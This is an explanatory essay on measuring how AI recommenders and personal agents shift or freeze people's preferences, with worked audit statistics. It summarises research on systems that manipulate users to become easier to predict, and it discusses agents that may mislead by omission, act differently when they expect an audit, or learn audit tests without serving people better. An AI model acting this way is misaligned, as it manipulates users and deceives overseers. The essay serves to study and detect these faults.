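A company can unintentionally end up with a system that changes people's preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can score higher by making better predictions or by changing users so they are easier to predict.

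In the researchers' simplest test, a system predicts two numbers that vary around zero. The best guess for both is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in the next round. A system that does this scores worse now but has an easier task later. Systems trained in the ordinary way almost never did it. Many did when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-performing systems with copies of the best, even though the measure of performance stayed the same.

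The researchers also built a toy news recommender, in which showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built this influence into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how much real readers' interests would change. They tried to remove the incentive by rotating systems between environments, so that a system would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

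A company runs a similar outer loop when it tries several versions of a personal agent and keeps the one with the highest approval after a month. That version may serve people best, or it may have changed their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Scoring the same outcomes three times

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to tell these apart. Let *xₜ* be the item a person chooses at time *t*, described by a list of features, and let *uₜ* be a list of how much she values each feature at that time. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to her, written *uₜ*·*xₜ*. The same items can then be scored against different preferences:

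*Current* = Σ *uₜ*·*xₜ*

*Earlier* = Σ *u*₀·*xₜ*

*Without the system* = Σ *nₜ*·*xₜ*

Here *u*₀ is what she wanted at the start, and *nₜ* is what she would have wanted at time *t* if the system had not influenced her. Nobody can observe *nₜ* directly, so Carroll and colleagues approximated it with the preferences of simulated users who saw items picked at random.

They compared a recommender trained to satisfy users immediately with one trained to maximise long-term engagement. They then added the earlier and no-system scores to the long-term recommender's objective, to penalise it for shifting users' preferences away from their earlier and no-system ones.

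| Recommender | Current preferences | Earlier preferences | Preferences without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the three when judged by users' current preferences, but the items it led them to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their earlier preferences. The users were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately made some tastes more profitable than others, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be with real recommenders. The researchers also had to assume they knew how preferences lead to choices, which an investigator would have to estimate for real people.

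*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which Carroll also co-wrote, extends the idea to AI decisions in general. In the standard model, a fixed function *R* gives the reward for each action and its result. The paper replaces it with *R*_θ, where θ stands for the person's preferences, which can change and which the AI can influence. The same action can then be good under one θ and bad under another, so telling the AI to maximise reward is incomplete unless somebody also decides which preferences count.

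Common training methods already make that choice, as *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) explains in its summary of this work. Imitation learning favours the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations. Training on people's ratings favours the preferences they have after using the system, as does an endorsement survey. A cautious alternative is to allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might have, but the system would then often do nothing.

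### What an 18-point gap means

For real agents, a holdout group can replace simulated users. Suppose a city lets residents' personal agents vote on how to spend neighbourhood budgets. It randomly picks 1,000 residents to go without an agent for a year and vote for themselves. At the start, residents with agents agree with 70% of the spending decisions. A year later, they agree with 80% of the new decisions, while the holdout group agrees with 62% of them.

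Because the city chose the holdout group at random, its answers estimate what the users would have thought without agents. The 10-point rise in users' agreement can therefore be split into two parts:

80 − 70 = (62 − 70) + (80 − 62) = −8 + 18

Without the agents' effect on users' answers, agreement would have fallen by 8 points. The new decisions may have suited residents less well, or residents' views may have changed for other reasons, such as a rise in local taxes. To find out which, the city could ask the holdout group to judge the first year's decisions again. If they still agreed with 70% of those, the fall would probably be due to the new decisions.

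The 18 points are the average effect of having an agent on agreement with these decisions. If 1,000 people in each group judged one decision each, the margin of error would be about 4 points. The 18 points are a net result, so the share of users whose minds were changed could be larger than 18%. For example, agents might have moved 25% of users from disagreeing to agreeing and 7% from agreeing to disagreeing.

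Users may rate decisions more highly because their own agents supported them, just as people defend a purchase they have already made, rather than because what they want has changed. To check this, the city could ask both groups to choose between pairs of projects without saying which ones the agents had backed. If the two groups made the same choices, the agents had changed users' ratings of the decisions but not their preferences between projects.

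### Learning or manipulation?

Even a real preference shift can be an improvement. Suppose the agents told their users that the drains were about to fail, and the users came to support repairs over a new playground. The holdout group might have agreed if they had known about the drains. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That is a large effect, and most people would welcome it.

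Krueger and colleagues also accept changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. An agent with an incentive to keep preferences the same might do better by hiding the news about the drains.

The city could give a random half of the holdout group a balanced briefing on the projects. If their agreement rose from 62% to 75%, information could explain up to 13 of the 18 points. The other 5 might come from one-sided arguments, repetition, or things people learn only by using an agent for a year. The city could also show users the arguments and sponsorships their agents left out. If many then changed their minds, that would be good evidence that the agents had misled them.

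Neither test is decisive. A briefing depends on who writes it, and a person may keep an opinion even after learning that it came from a misleading source. The chatbot experiments are similarly ambiguous. People found AI more supportive than they had expected, which looks like learning. But nobody can learn in five minutes what it is like to confide less in friends, and even 28 days may be too short.

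### When the holdout group changes too

Residents without agents still talk to neighbours who have them. They also read the same local news and use the same parks, which the agents' votes have changed. If users' new views spread to the holdout group, the gap between the two groups will understate the agents' influence. For example, suppose only 53% of people with no contact with agents or their users would have agreed with the decisions. The true effect on users is then 27 points. If a third of that effect spread to the holdout group, the group's agreement would rise to 62%, and the city would measure only 18 points.

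The gap could also be too large, because people who resent having to wait for an agent may judge the agents' decisions more harshly. The city could reduce both problems by assigning whole neighbourhoods at random, so that most of a person's neighbours would be in the same group. But it would need many neighbourhoods, because neighbours tend to share opinions.

Once nearly everyone has an agent, the few who refuse will be unusual, and comparing them with users will reveal little about the agents' effects. Investigators could instead pay some users to stop for a while. Kanwal and Tran describe such a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But this method reveals only the effects that wear off. If a man still prefers ready meals after two months without his agent, the agent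 may have changed his taste permanently, or he may have preferred them before he started using it.

Investigators could still compare agents with one another. The OpenAI experiment had no group without AI, yet it found that the type of conversation mattered. A company could likewise randomly assign users to different versions of an agent and compare what each group came to want. This would miss any shift that all the versions caused equally. To detect that, investigators need records of what people wanted before they had agents, but those records become less useful as circumstances change.

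### Agents that keep people as they were

Agents can also fail by holding people to old preferences. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model this with three changing quantities: a person's values, her agent's picture of them, and the values that would suit her current circumstances. The agent's picture is an average of her values over time, with more weight on recent ones. At each step, her values move part of the way towards those that would suit her circumstances, but the agent's influence pulls them back towards its older picture.

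If circumstances change at a steady speed, the person's values end up behind them by

*lag* = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) steps

where *α* is the strength of the agent's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from experience. With the paper's standard settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), her values suit the circumstances of 40 steps ago. Without the agent's pull they would be 20 steps behind, and with *α* = 0.4 they would be 100 steps behind.

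But the agent's picture of her is always 1/*λ*, or 10, steps behind her actual values, no matter how strong its pull. An auditor who checked only how well the agent understood its principal would therefore get the same result in every case. The person might see no reason to stop using the agent, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. If institutions also follow what people want, the lag slows them down too.

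The model uses no human data, and some of its conclusions follow from its assumptions. In the model, the agent can pull a person back towards her past but can never tell her that something has changed, so a weaker pull is always better. The model also treats adapting to circumstances as a benefit, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes right. They propose that the agent loosen its pull and update faster when the person falls behind changing circumstances. To do that, the agent would have to judge which values suit her circumstances, and a mistake could lead it to abandon values she still holds.

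In the city example, this fault could produce exactly the same 80% and 62%. The users' views might have stayed the same while everyone else's changed. Scoring the new decisions against the preferences that users recorded before they had agents would separate the two cases:

| Preferences used to judge the new decisions | If agents changed users' views | If agents kept users' views the same |
|---|---|---|
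| Users' current preferences | 80% | 80% |
| Users' earlier preferences | 63% | 79% |
| Holdout group's current preferences | 62% | 62% |

To get the middle row, the city has to ask users at the start about a wide range of possible projects, including the kinds that might come up later. Asking them afterward to remember what they used to want won't work.

### Setting limits on change

If agents can do harm both by changing preferences and by preserving them, keeping people's preferences fixed is a poor goal. Kanwal and Tran instead propose managing how preferences change, with an AI system trying to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. It should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values, lead her into choices she later rejects, change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should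 keep her options open.

A holdout group is most useful for checking the limit on how much preferences change. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline, then add up these distances over time and set a maximum total. They add a second limit to control the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance at each step. With a limit of 10 points, agents could shift users by 10 points in the first week without exceeding it. To control speed, the limit would have to apply to how much the distance grows from one week to the next.

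Checking whether people later reject their choices is harder, because they judge those choices by preferences the system may have shaped. The Claude users who gave good ratings to conversations that left them with false beliefs might easily pass this test. The constraint on factual beliefs is meant to catch such cases, but it doesn't apply to changes in taste or moral outlook.

Kanwal and Tran offer an untested framework and leave its limits and baseline open. They suggest that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, and accept that people left alone are a poor baseline when addiction or discrimination has shaped what they want. The choice can make a large difference. If a group of residents with human advisers agreed with 76% of the city's decisions, the agents' influence would be 4 points measured against that group and 18 points measured against residents who had no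 help. The city would have to choose its baseline before the agents started voting, while it could still form both groups.

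## A repeated audit worked through with numbers

Suppose a consumer agency audits a shopping platform where personal agents make a million decisions a month. All figures in this example are illustrative. The agency wants to know what share of these decisions the agents' principals endorse, and whether that share is falling.

### Which decisions to sample

Each month she draws 2,000 decisions from the platform's complete log and asks each principal whether they approve of the result. If every decision had the same chance of selection, only about 40 would come from the 20,000 that were costly or irreversible, such as a non-refundable holiday or a cancelled insurance policy. If half the principals replied, she would have 20 answers about the decisions that can do the most damage. So she samples these more heavily:

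| Illustrative month | Costly or irreversible | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Principals asked | 200 | 1,800 |
| Replies | 100 | 900 |
| Approve | 60 (60%) | 724 (80.4%) |

Overall, 784 of the 1,000 replies are approvals, or 78.4%. This is too low for the market as a whole, because a tenth of the replies concern costly decisions, which make up only 2% of the total. The auditor corrects for this by weighting each reply by the inverse of the decision's chance of selection. She picked one costly decision in 100 and one ordinary decision in 544, so the replies get weights of 100 and 544. The weighted endorsement rate is

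0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 80.4% = 80%

The standard error is about √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points.

This is a rate per decision, so a principal whose agent makes 200 small purchases a month counts 200 times as much as one whose agent makes one. To estimate the rate for the average principal, she would also divide each weight by the number of decisions that person's agent made.

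### The half who did not reply

The margin of error does not account for the 1,000 people who never answered. True endorsement is 40% if none of them approve (80% of the half who answered) and 90% if all of them do.

In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) explain that the width of this range always equals the share of people who don't reply, however large the sample. If a pollster knows nothing about the non-respondents, they recommend reporting the middle of the range, which here is 65%. They also propose a "total margin of error", a worst-case figure for sampling error and non-response together, which here is 25 points. One of their examples is a 2024 election poll that got 1,532 responses after calling more than 113,000 voters. The published margin was 2.8 points, but their formula gives about 49.

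Election polls are rarely that wrong. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polling errors were about twice as large as the stated margins implied, according to the statistics blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative. However, pollsters can check their methods against election results, whereas the auditor never learns the true endorsement rate.

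She can narrow the range by following up with some of the people who didn't reply. In *Attenuating the nonresponse bias in hunting bag surveys*, Aubry and Guillemain (2019) recommend interviewing a random subset of non-respondents by phone or in person when estimating how many animals hunters kill. Hunters who shot nothing are less likely to return the form, so the returned forms give too high a total.

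Suppose the auditor picks 200 of the 1,000 at random, calls them repeatedly and pays them for their time. Of these, 180 answer and 108 approve. She still knows nothing about the other 20, so the possible range is

Lowest: 40% + 50% × 108/200 = 67%

Highest: 40% + 50% × 128/200 = 72%

The range has shrunk from 50 points to 5, although sampling error still adds a few points at each end. If the 20 are like the 180, endorsement is 70%, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is larger than before because 180 people now represent 1,000.

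This works only if nearly everyone in the final subset answers. Aubry and Guillemain advise a response rate of at least 90% at that stage, but one hunting survey they cite reached only 75%, which would leave the auditor with a range of 12.5 points. People may also give kinder answers to an interviewer than on a form. To measure this effect, she could assign a random part of the original sample to phone interviews from the start.

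### Losing half a point a month

Comparing one month with the next is a poor way to find drift. The difference between two months has a standard error of √2 × 1.3, or 1.8 points. A fall has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 5 points, for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If endorsement falls by 0.5 points a month, each comparison has about a 5% chance of showing a significant fall, compared with 2.5% if nothing is changing. Endorsement could therefore drop 6 points in a year without any monthly comparison showing a significant fall.

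She should instead compare each month with a fixed baseline, such as the average for the first year. That average is based on 12,000 replies, so it adds little error, and she could reliably detect a fall of about 3.7 points. At 0.5 points a month, a decline would take about eight months to reach that size. If the platform replaced the baseline every January with the previous year's average, the comparison would miss much of the earlier loss.

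A cumulative-sum test can find a slow fall sooner by adding up evidence from successive months. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, sets out the method, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each month the auditor takes the shortfall from the baseline, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would be negative, she sets it to zero:

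*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ*₋₁ + (80 − *xₙ*) − 0.65)

Here *xₙ* is the month's endorsement rate in per cent. The allowance is half the fall she most wants to detect, in this case 1.3 points. It pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. She raises an alarm if the total exceeds the threshold of 3.7.

| Illustrative month | Endorsement | Shortfall minus 0.65 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
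| 1 | 80.3% | −0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 78.1% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.15 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 1.75 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 77.9% | 1.45 | 4.60 |

No single month is significantly below the previous month or the baseline, but the total passes 3.7 in the fifth month.

A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm but also more false ones. The figures below come from applying Bourazas's table and formula to this audit:

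| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a lasting fall of 1.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 50 months | 5 months |
| 3.7 | 100 months | 6 months |
| 5.7 | 500 months | 9 months |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only leads to a few hundred extra interviews, one false alarm every four years is acceptable in exchange for finding a real fall sooner. The auditor will want a higher threshold if an alarm stops the platform from operating.

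False alarms can be much more common than in the table. If she sets the baseline just 0.3 points too high, the 3.7 threshold gives one about every three years instead of every eight. Bourazas also shows that a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. Endorsement might well be correlated from month to month, for example if people are less happy with their purchases for several months after Christmas. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern and test the deviations from it. Running separate tests also adds false alarms, so if she tests ten product categories and each gives a false alarm every 100 months, she should expect one about every ten months.

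Non-response can completely hide a fall in approval. Suppose that 1,400 of the 2,000 principals approve at first, and that 800 of those who approve reply, along with 200 of the 600 who disapprove. The replies show 80% approval. A year later only 1,200 approve. They reply at the same rate as before, but people who disapprove have grown tired of complaining, and only 21% of them reply, down from 33%. The replies still show 80% approval, although true approval has fallen from 70% to 60%. The only warning is a drop in the overall response rate from 50% to 43%. The auditor therefore needs to track the response rate and keep making the follow-up calls, even though the estimates based on them are noisier.

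### Checking for careless approval

Some people may approve their agent's decisions without really looking at them. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, Krueger suggests testing for this by sending people examples they should flag and seeing whether they do.

The auditor can adapt this by adding invented decisions to the survey, such as buying a $90 phone charger for someone who had set a limit of $40. She also adds decisions she knows are good, such as buying an item the principal had already chosen. She tells everyone in advance that some decisions are tests, and identifies them afterwards so that nobody acts on a purchase that never happened.

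Suppose people approve 95% of the good decisions and 40% of the bad ones. If *g* is the share of real decisions that are good, the observed approval rate is

0.80 = 0.95*g* + 0.40(1 − *g*) = 0.40 + 0.55*g*

*g* = 0.40/0.55 = 0.73

So about 73% of the decisions are good. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because they estimated the false positive rate from only 32 uninfected people.

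The audit would have a similar problem, because with 100 answers about test decisions of each kind, the standard error of the 73% is about 4.4 points. The correction also becomes less stable as people become less careful, because the auditor divides by the difference between the approval rates for good and bad test decisions. If people approved of both equally often, the difference would be zero and their answers would contain no information about quality.

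The calculation assumes that every decision is clearly good or bad, which is reasonable for a broken spending limit but not for a choice between two decent hotels. It also assumes that people judge real decisions as they judge the test ones. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot than a $90 charger. If people approve 60% of the real mistakes, *g* is only 0.20/0.35, or 57%.

The approval rates for test decisions can also change over time. If people get tired of the survey and start approving 50% of bad decisions instead of 40%, an observed rate of 80% means that 67% of decisions are good. The share of good decisions could fall from 73% to 67% while the observed rate stays at 80%, so the auditor has to repeat the test regularly. Reusing old rates assumes that they have stayed constant. *From case counts to probability sampling* makes the same assumption about a test's error rates when it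 simulates a year of disease surveys.

She also has to combine this correction with the one for non-response. The follow-up calls suggested that true endorsement was 70%. If the people she reached by phone are as careless as the others, the share of good decisions is 0.30/0.55, or 55%, even though the measured endorsement rate was 80%.

### Adding AI judgements to the human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human answers to correct the bias in a much larger set of AI judgements. In the simplest version, described by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the estimate is

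AI approval in the large sample − (AI approval − human approval in the small sample)

Suppose an AI judge approves 86% of 100,000 randomly chosen decisions. On another 1,000 decisions that principals also rated, it approves 87.5% and the principals approve 80%. The judge's approval rate is 7.5 points too high, so the estimate for the market is 86 − 7.5, or 78.5%. This is lower than the principals' 80% because the 1,000 decisions were probably slightly better than average, going by the judge's ratings.

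This is more precise than using the human answers alone only if the judge and the principal agree often enough about the same decisions. If they disagree on 10% of decisions, the standard error falls from 1.3 points to 1.0, about what 1,700 human replies would give without the judge. If they disagree on 25%, it rises to 1.6, and the auditor would do better to ignore the judge.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by using the data to set the weight of the AI judgements. The judge that disagrees on 25% of decisions would get a weight of about 0.1 and have almost no effect. With a very large number of AI judgements, this method reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between AI and human answers. With a judge as weak as Peng and colleagues' digital twins (a correlation of about 0.2), 1,000 human replies would give as precise an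 estimate as about 1,040 replies without AI judgements. At the correlation of 0.59 that Kinzinger and Hartmann reported, they would be equivalent to about 1,530.

The method works even if the judge shares the agents' errors, as long as the human answers are accurate and come from a random sample of the same decisions. If unhappy people don't reply or careless people approve of everything, the correction will be wrong, and adding more AI judgements won't fix it.

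Reusing old human answers can also mislead the auditor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that applying the same correction to both models could make the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. This happened because the AI judge was better at assessing one model's answers than the other's.

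An upgrade to the platform's agents could cause the same problem. Suppose the judge approves 90% of good decisions and 30% of bad ones. The new agents give more persuasive explanations, so the judge now approves 40% of their bad decisions, and still 90% of their good ones. If the share of good decisions falls from 73% to 70%, the judge's approval rate rises from 73.8% to 75%. An auditor who corrects this rate with the old error rates would report that the share of good decisions had risen to 75%.

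If an upgrade changes how many decisions are good but not the judge's error rates, old human answers can still be useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in that case, whereas prediction-powered inference can be biased. But the auditor needs some new human answers to tell whether the error rates have changed.

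### Telling the faults apart

Krueger objects to measures that only count how much people use AI, since heavy use can be good for them. Endorsement is more informative, but it can stay at 80% for several reasons. The auditor therefore adds a holdout group of 1,000 people without agents, who judge a sample of users' purchases without knowing whose they are. Once a year, a deliberative panel judges 50 purchases after a balanced briefing. The table shows what she might find a year later, if only one thing has changed:

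| Illustrative result | Users approve | Users approve planted bad decisions | Holdout group approves | Panel approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 40% | 70% | 68% |
| Agents make worse choices | 70% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Users check less carefully | 84% | 55% | 70% | 68% |
| Agents have changed what users want | 80% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Users have learned something useful | 80% | 40% | 60% | 68% |
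| Agents add a cost that few people notice | 80% | 40% | 70% | 50% |

When agents make worse choices, every group approves less. If the agents have changed users' preferences to fit those choices, users remain satisfied while everyone else approves less. A similar pattern can appear when users have learned something, such as that a cheap brand is as reliable as an expensive one. The panel can help to distinguish the two cases, because in the second its members also approve of the purchases once they hear the evidence about the brand. The panel can also expose a hidden cost, such as a commission that makes agents favour certain shops, but only if the briefing mentions it.

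Other causes can produce the same patterns. If prices rise everywhere, all the groups may approve less even though the agents are as good as before. To check this, the auditor can ask the holdout group about purchases they made themselves. Two changes can also cancel out. Users might become less careful just as the agents get worse, leaving approval at 80%. The auditor would then detect these changes only through the planted decisions and the other groups.

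The panel is the least precise of these measures because it judges so few purchases. If approval has a standard deviation of 20 points across purchases, the margin of error for a year-to-year change is about 8 points, so the panel could easily miss a 5-point fall.

None of the groups can show whether outcomes would follow a change in what people want. To find out, the auditor needs test accounts whose instructions she changes at random and, for group decisions, records of who could settle the outcome. Krueger suggests that when people become less able to predict what a system will do, that is another useful sign of lost influence. The auditor could ask principals to guess their agent's next choice and see whether their guesses get worse over the years.

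### Who could run the audit

The platform could run the audit most cheaply, since it already has the log and can contact its users. But it would benefit from a good result, and could get one by leaving out unfavorable decisions or choosing a favorable baseline. A regulator or consumer group would have less reason to skew the result, but would need the legal right or a contract to draw its own sample.

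Even an independent audit may achieve little if nobody acts on it. A reply to Krueger's post points out that oversight can fail because institutions fear liability or respond slowly to faults they have correctly identified. The auditor and the platform should therefore agree in advance on the baseline, the alarm threshold and what happens after an alarm, and publish all three.

The auditor needs the complete log, including the offers that agents rejected. To help her detect later changes, the platform could give her a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal decisions that the platform had never recorded, so she should also compare the log with some users' bank statements, with their permission.

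The log will contain private details about medicines, debts and surprise presents. A separate organisation could hold the names and send out the surveys, so that the auditor sees only coded records and the platform doesn't know who was asked. The auditor should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, because others might recognise their members. Some people will still refuse to take part. If 10% of principals opt out completely, the range of possible endorsement rates widens by nearly 10 points, and follow-up calls can't narrow it.

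Agents might also behave differently when they expect an audit. A test account with no purchase history is easy to recognise, so the auditor should rely mainly on real accounts and select decisions only after the agents have made them. To check for special treatment, she could choose 2,000 accounts at random and tell the platform in advance which 1,000 she will examine, then survey the principals of all 2,000. If half the principals in each group reply, approval more than about 5 percentage points higher in the announced group would suggest that the platform or its agents treat people better when they know she is watching.

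The platform could also train its agents on the audit's answers until they avoid only the faults the auditor tests for. But it needs some of those answers to fix real problems, so she could release half of the test decisions each year and replace them with new ones. If the agents then improved on the released tests but not on the secret ones, they would probably have learned the tests without getting better at serving people.
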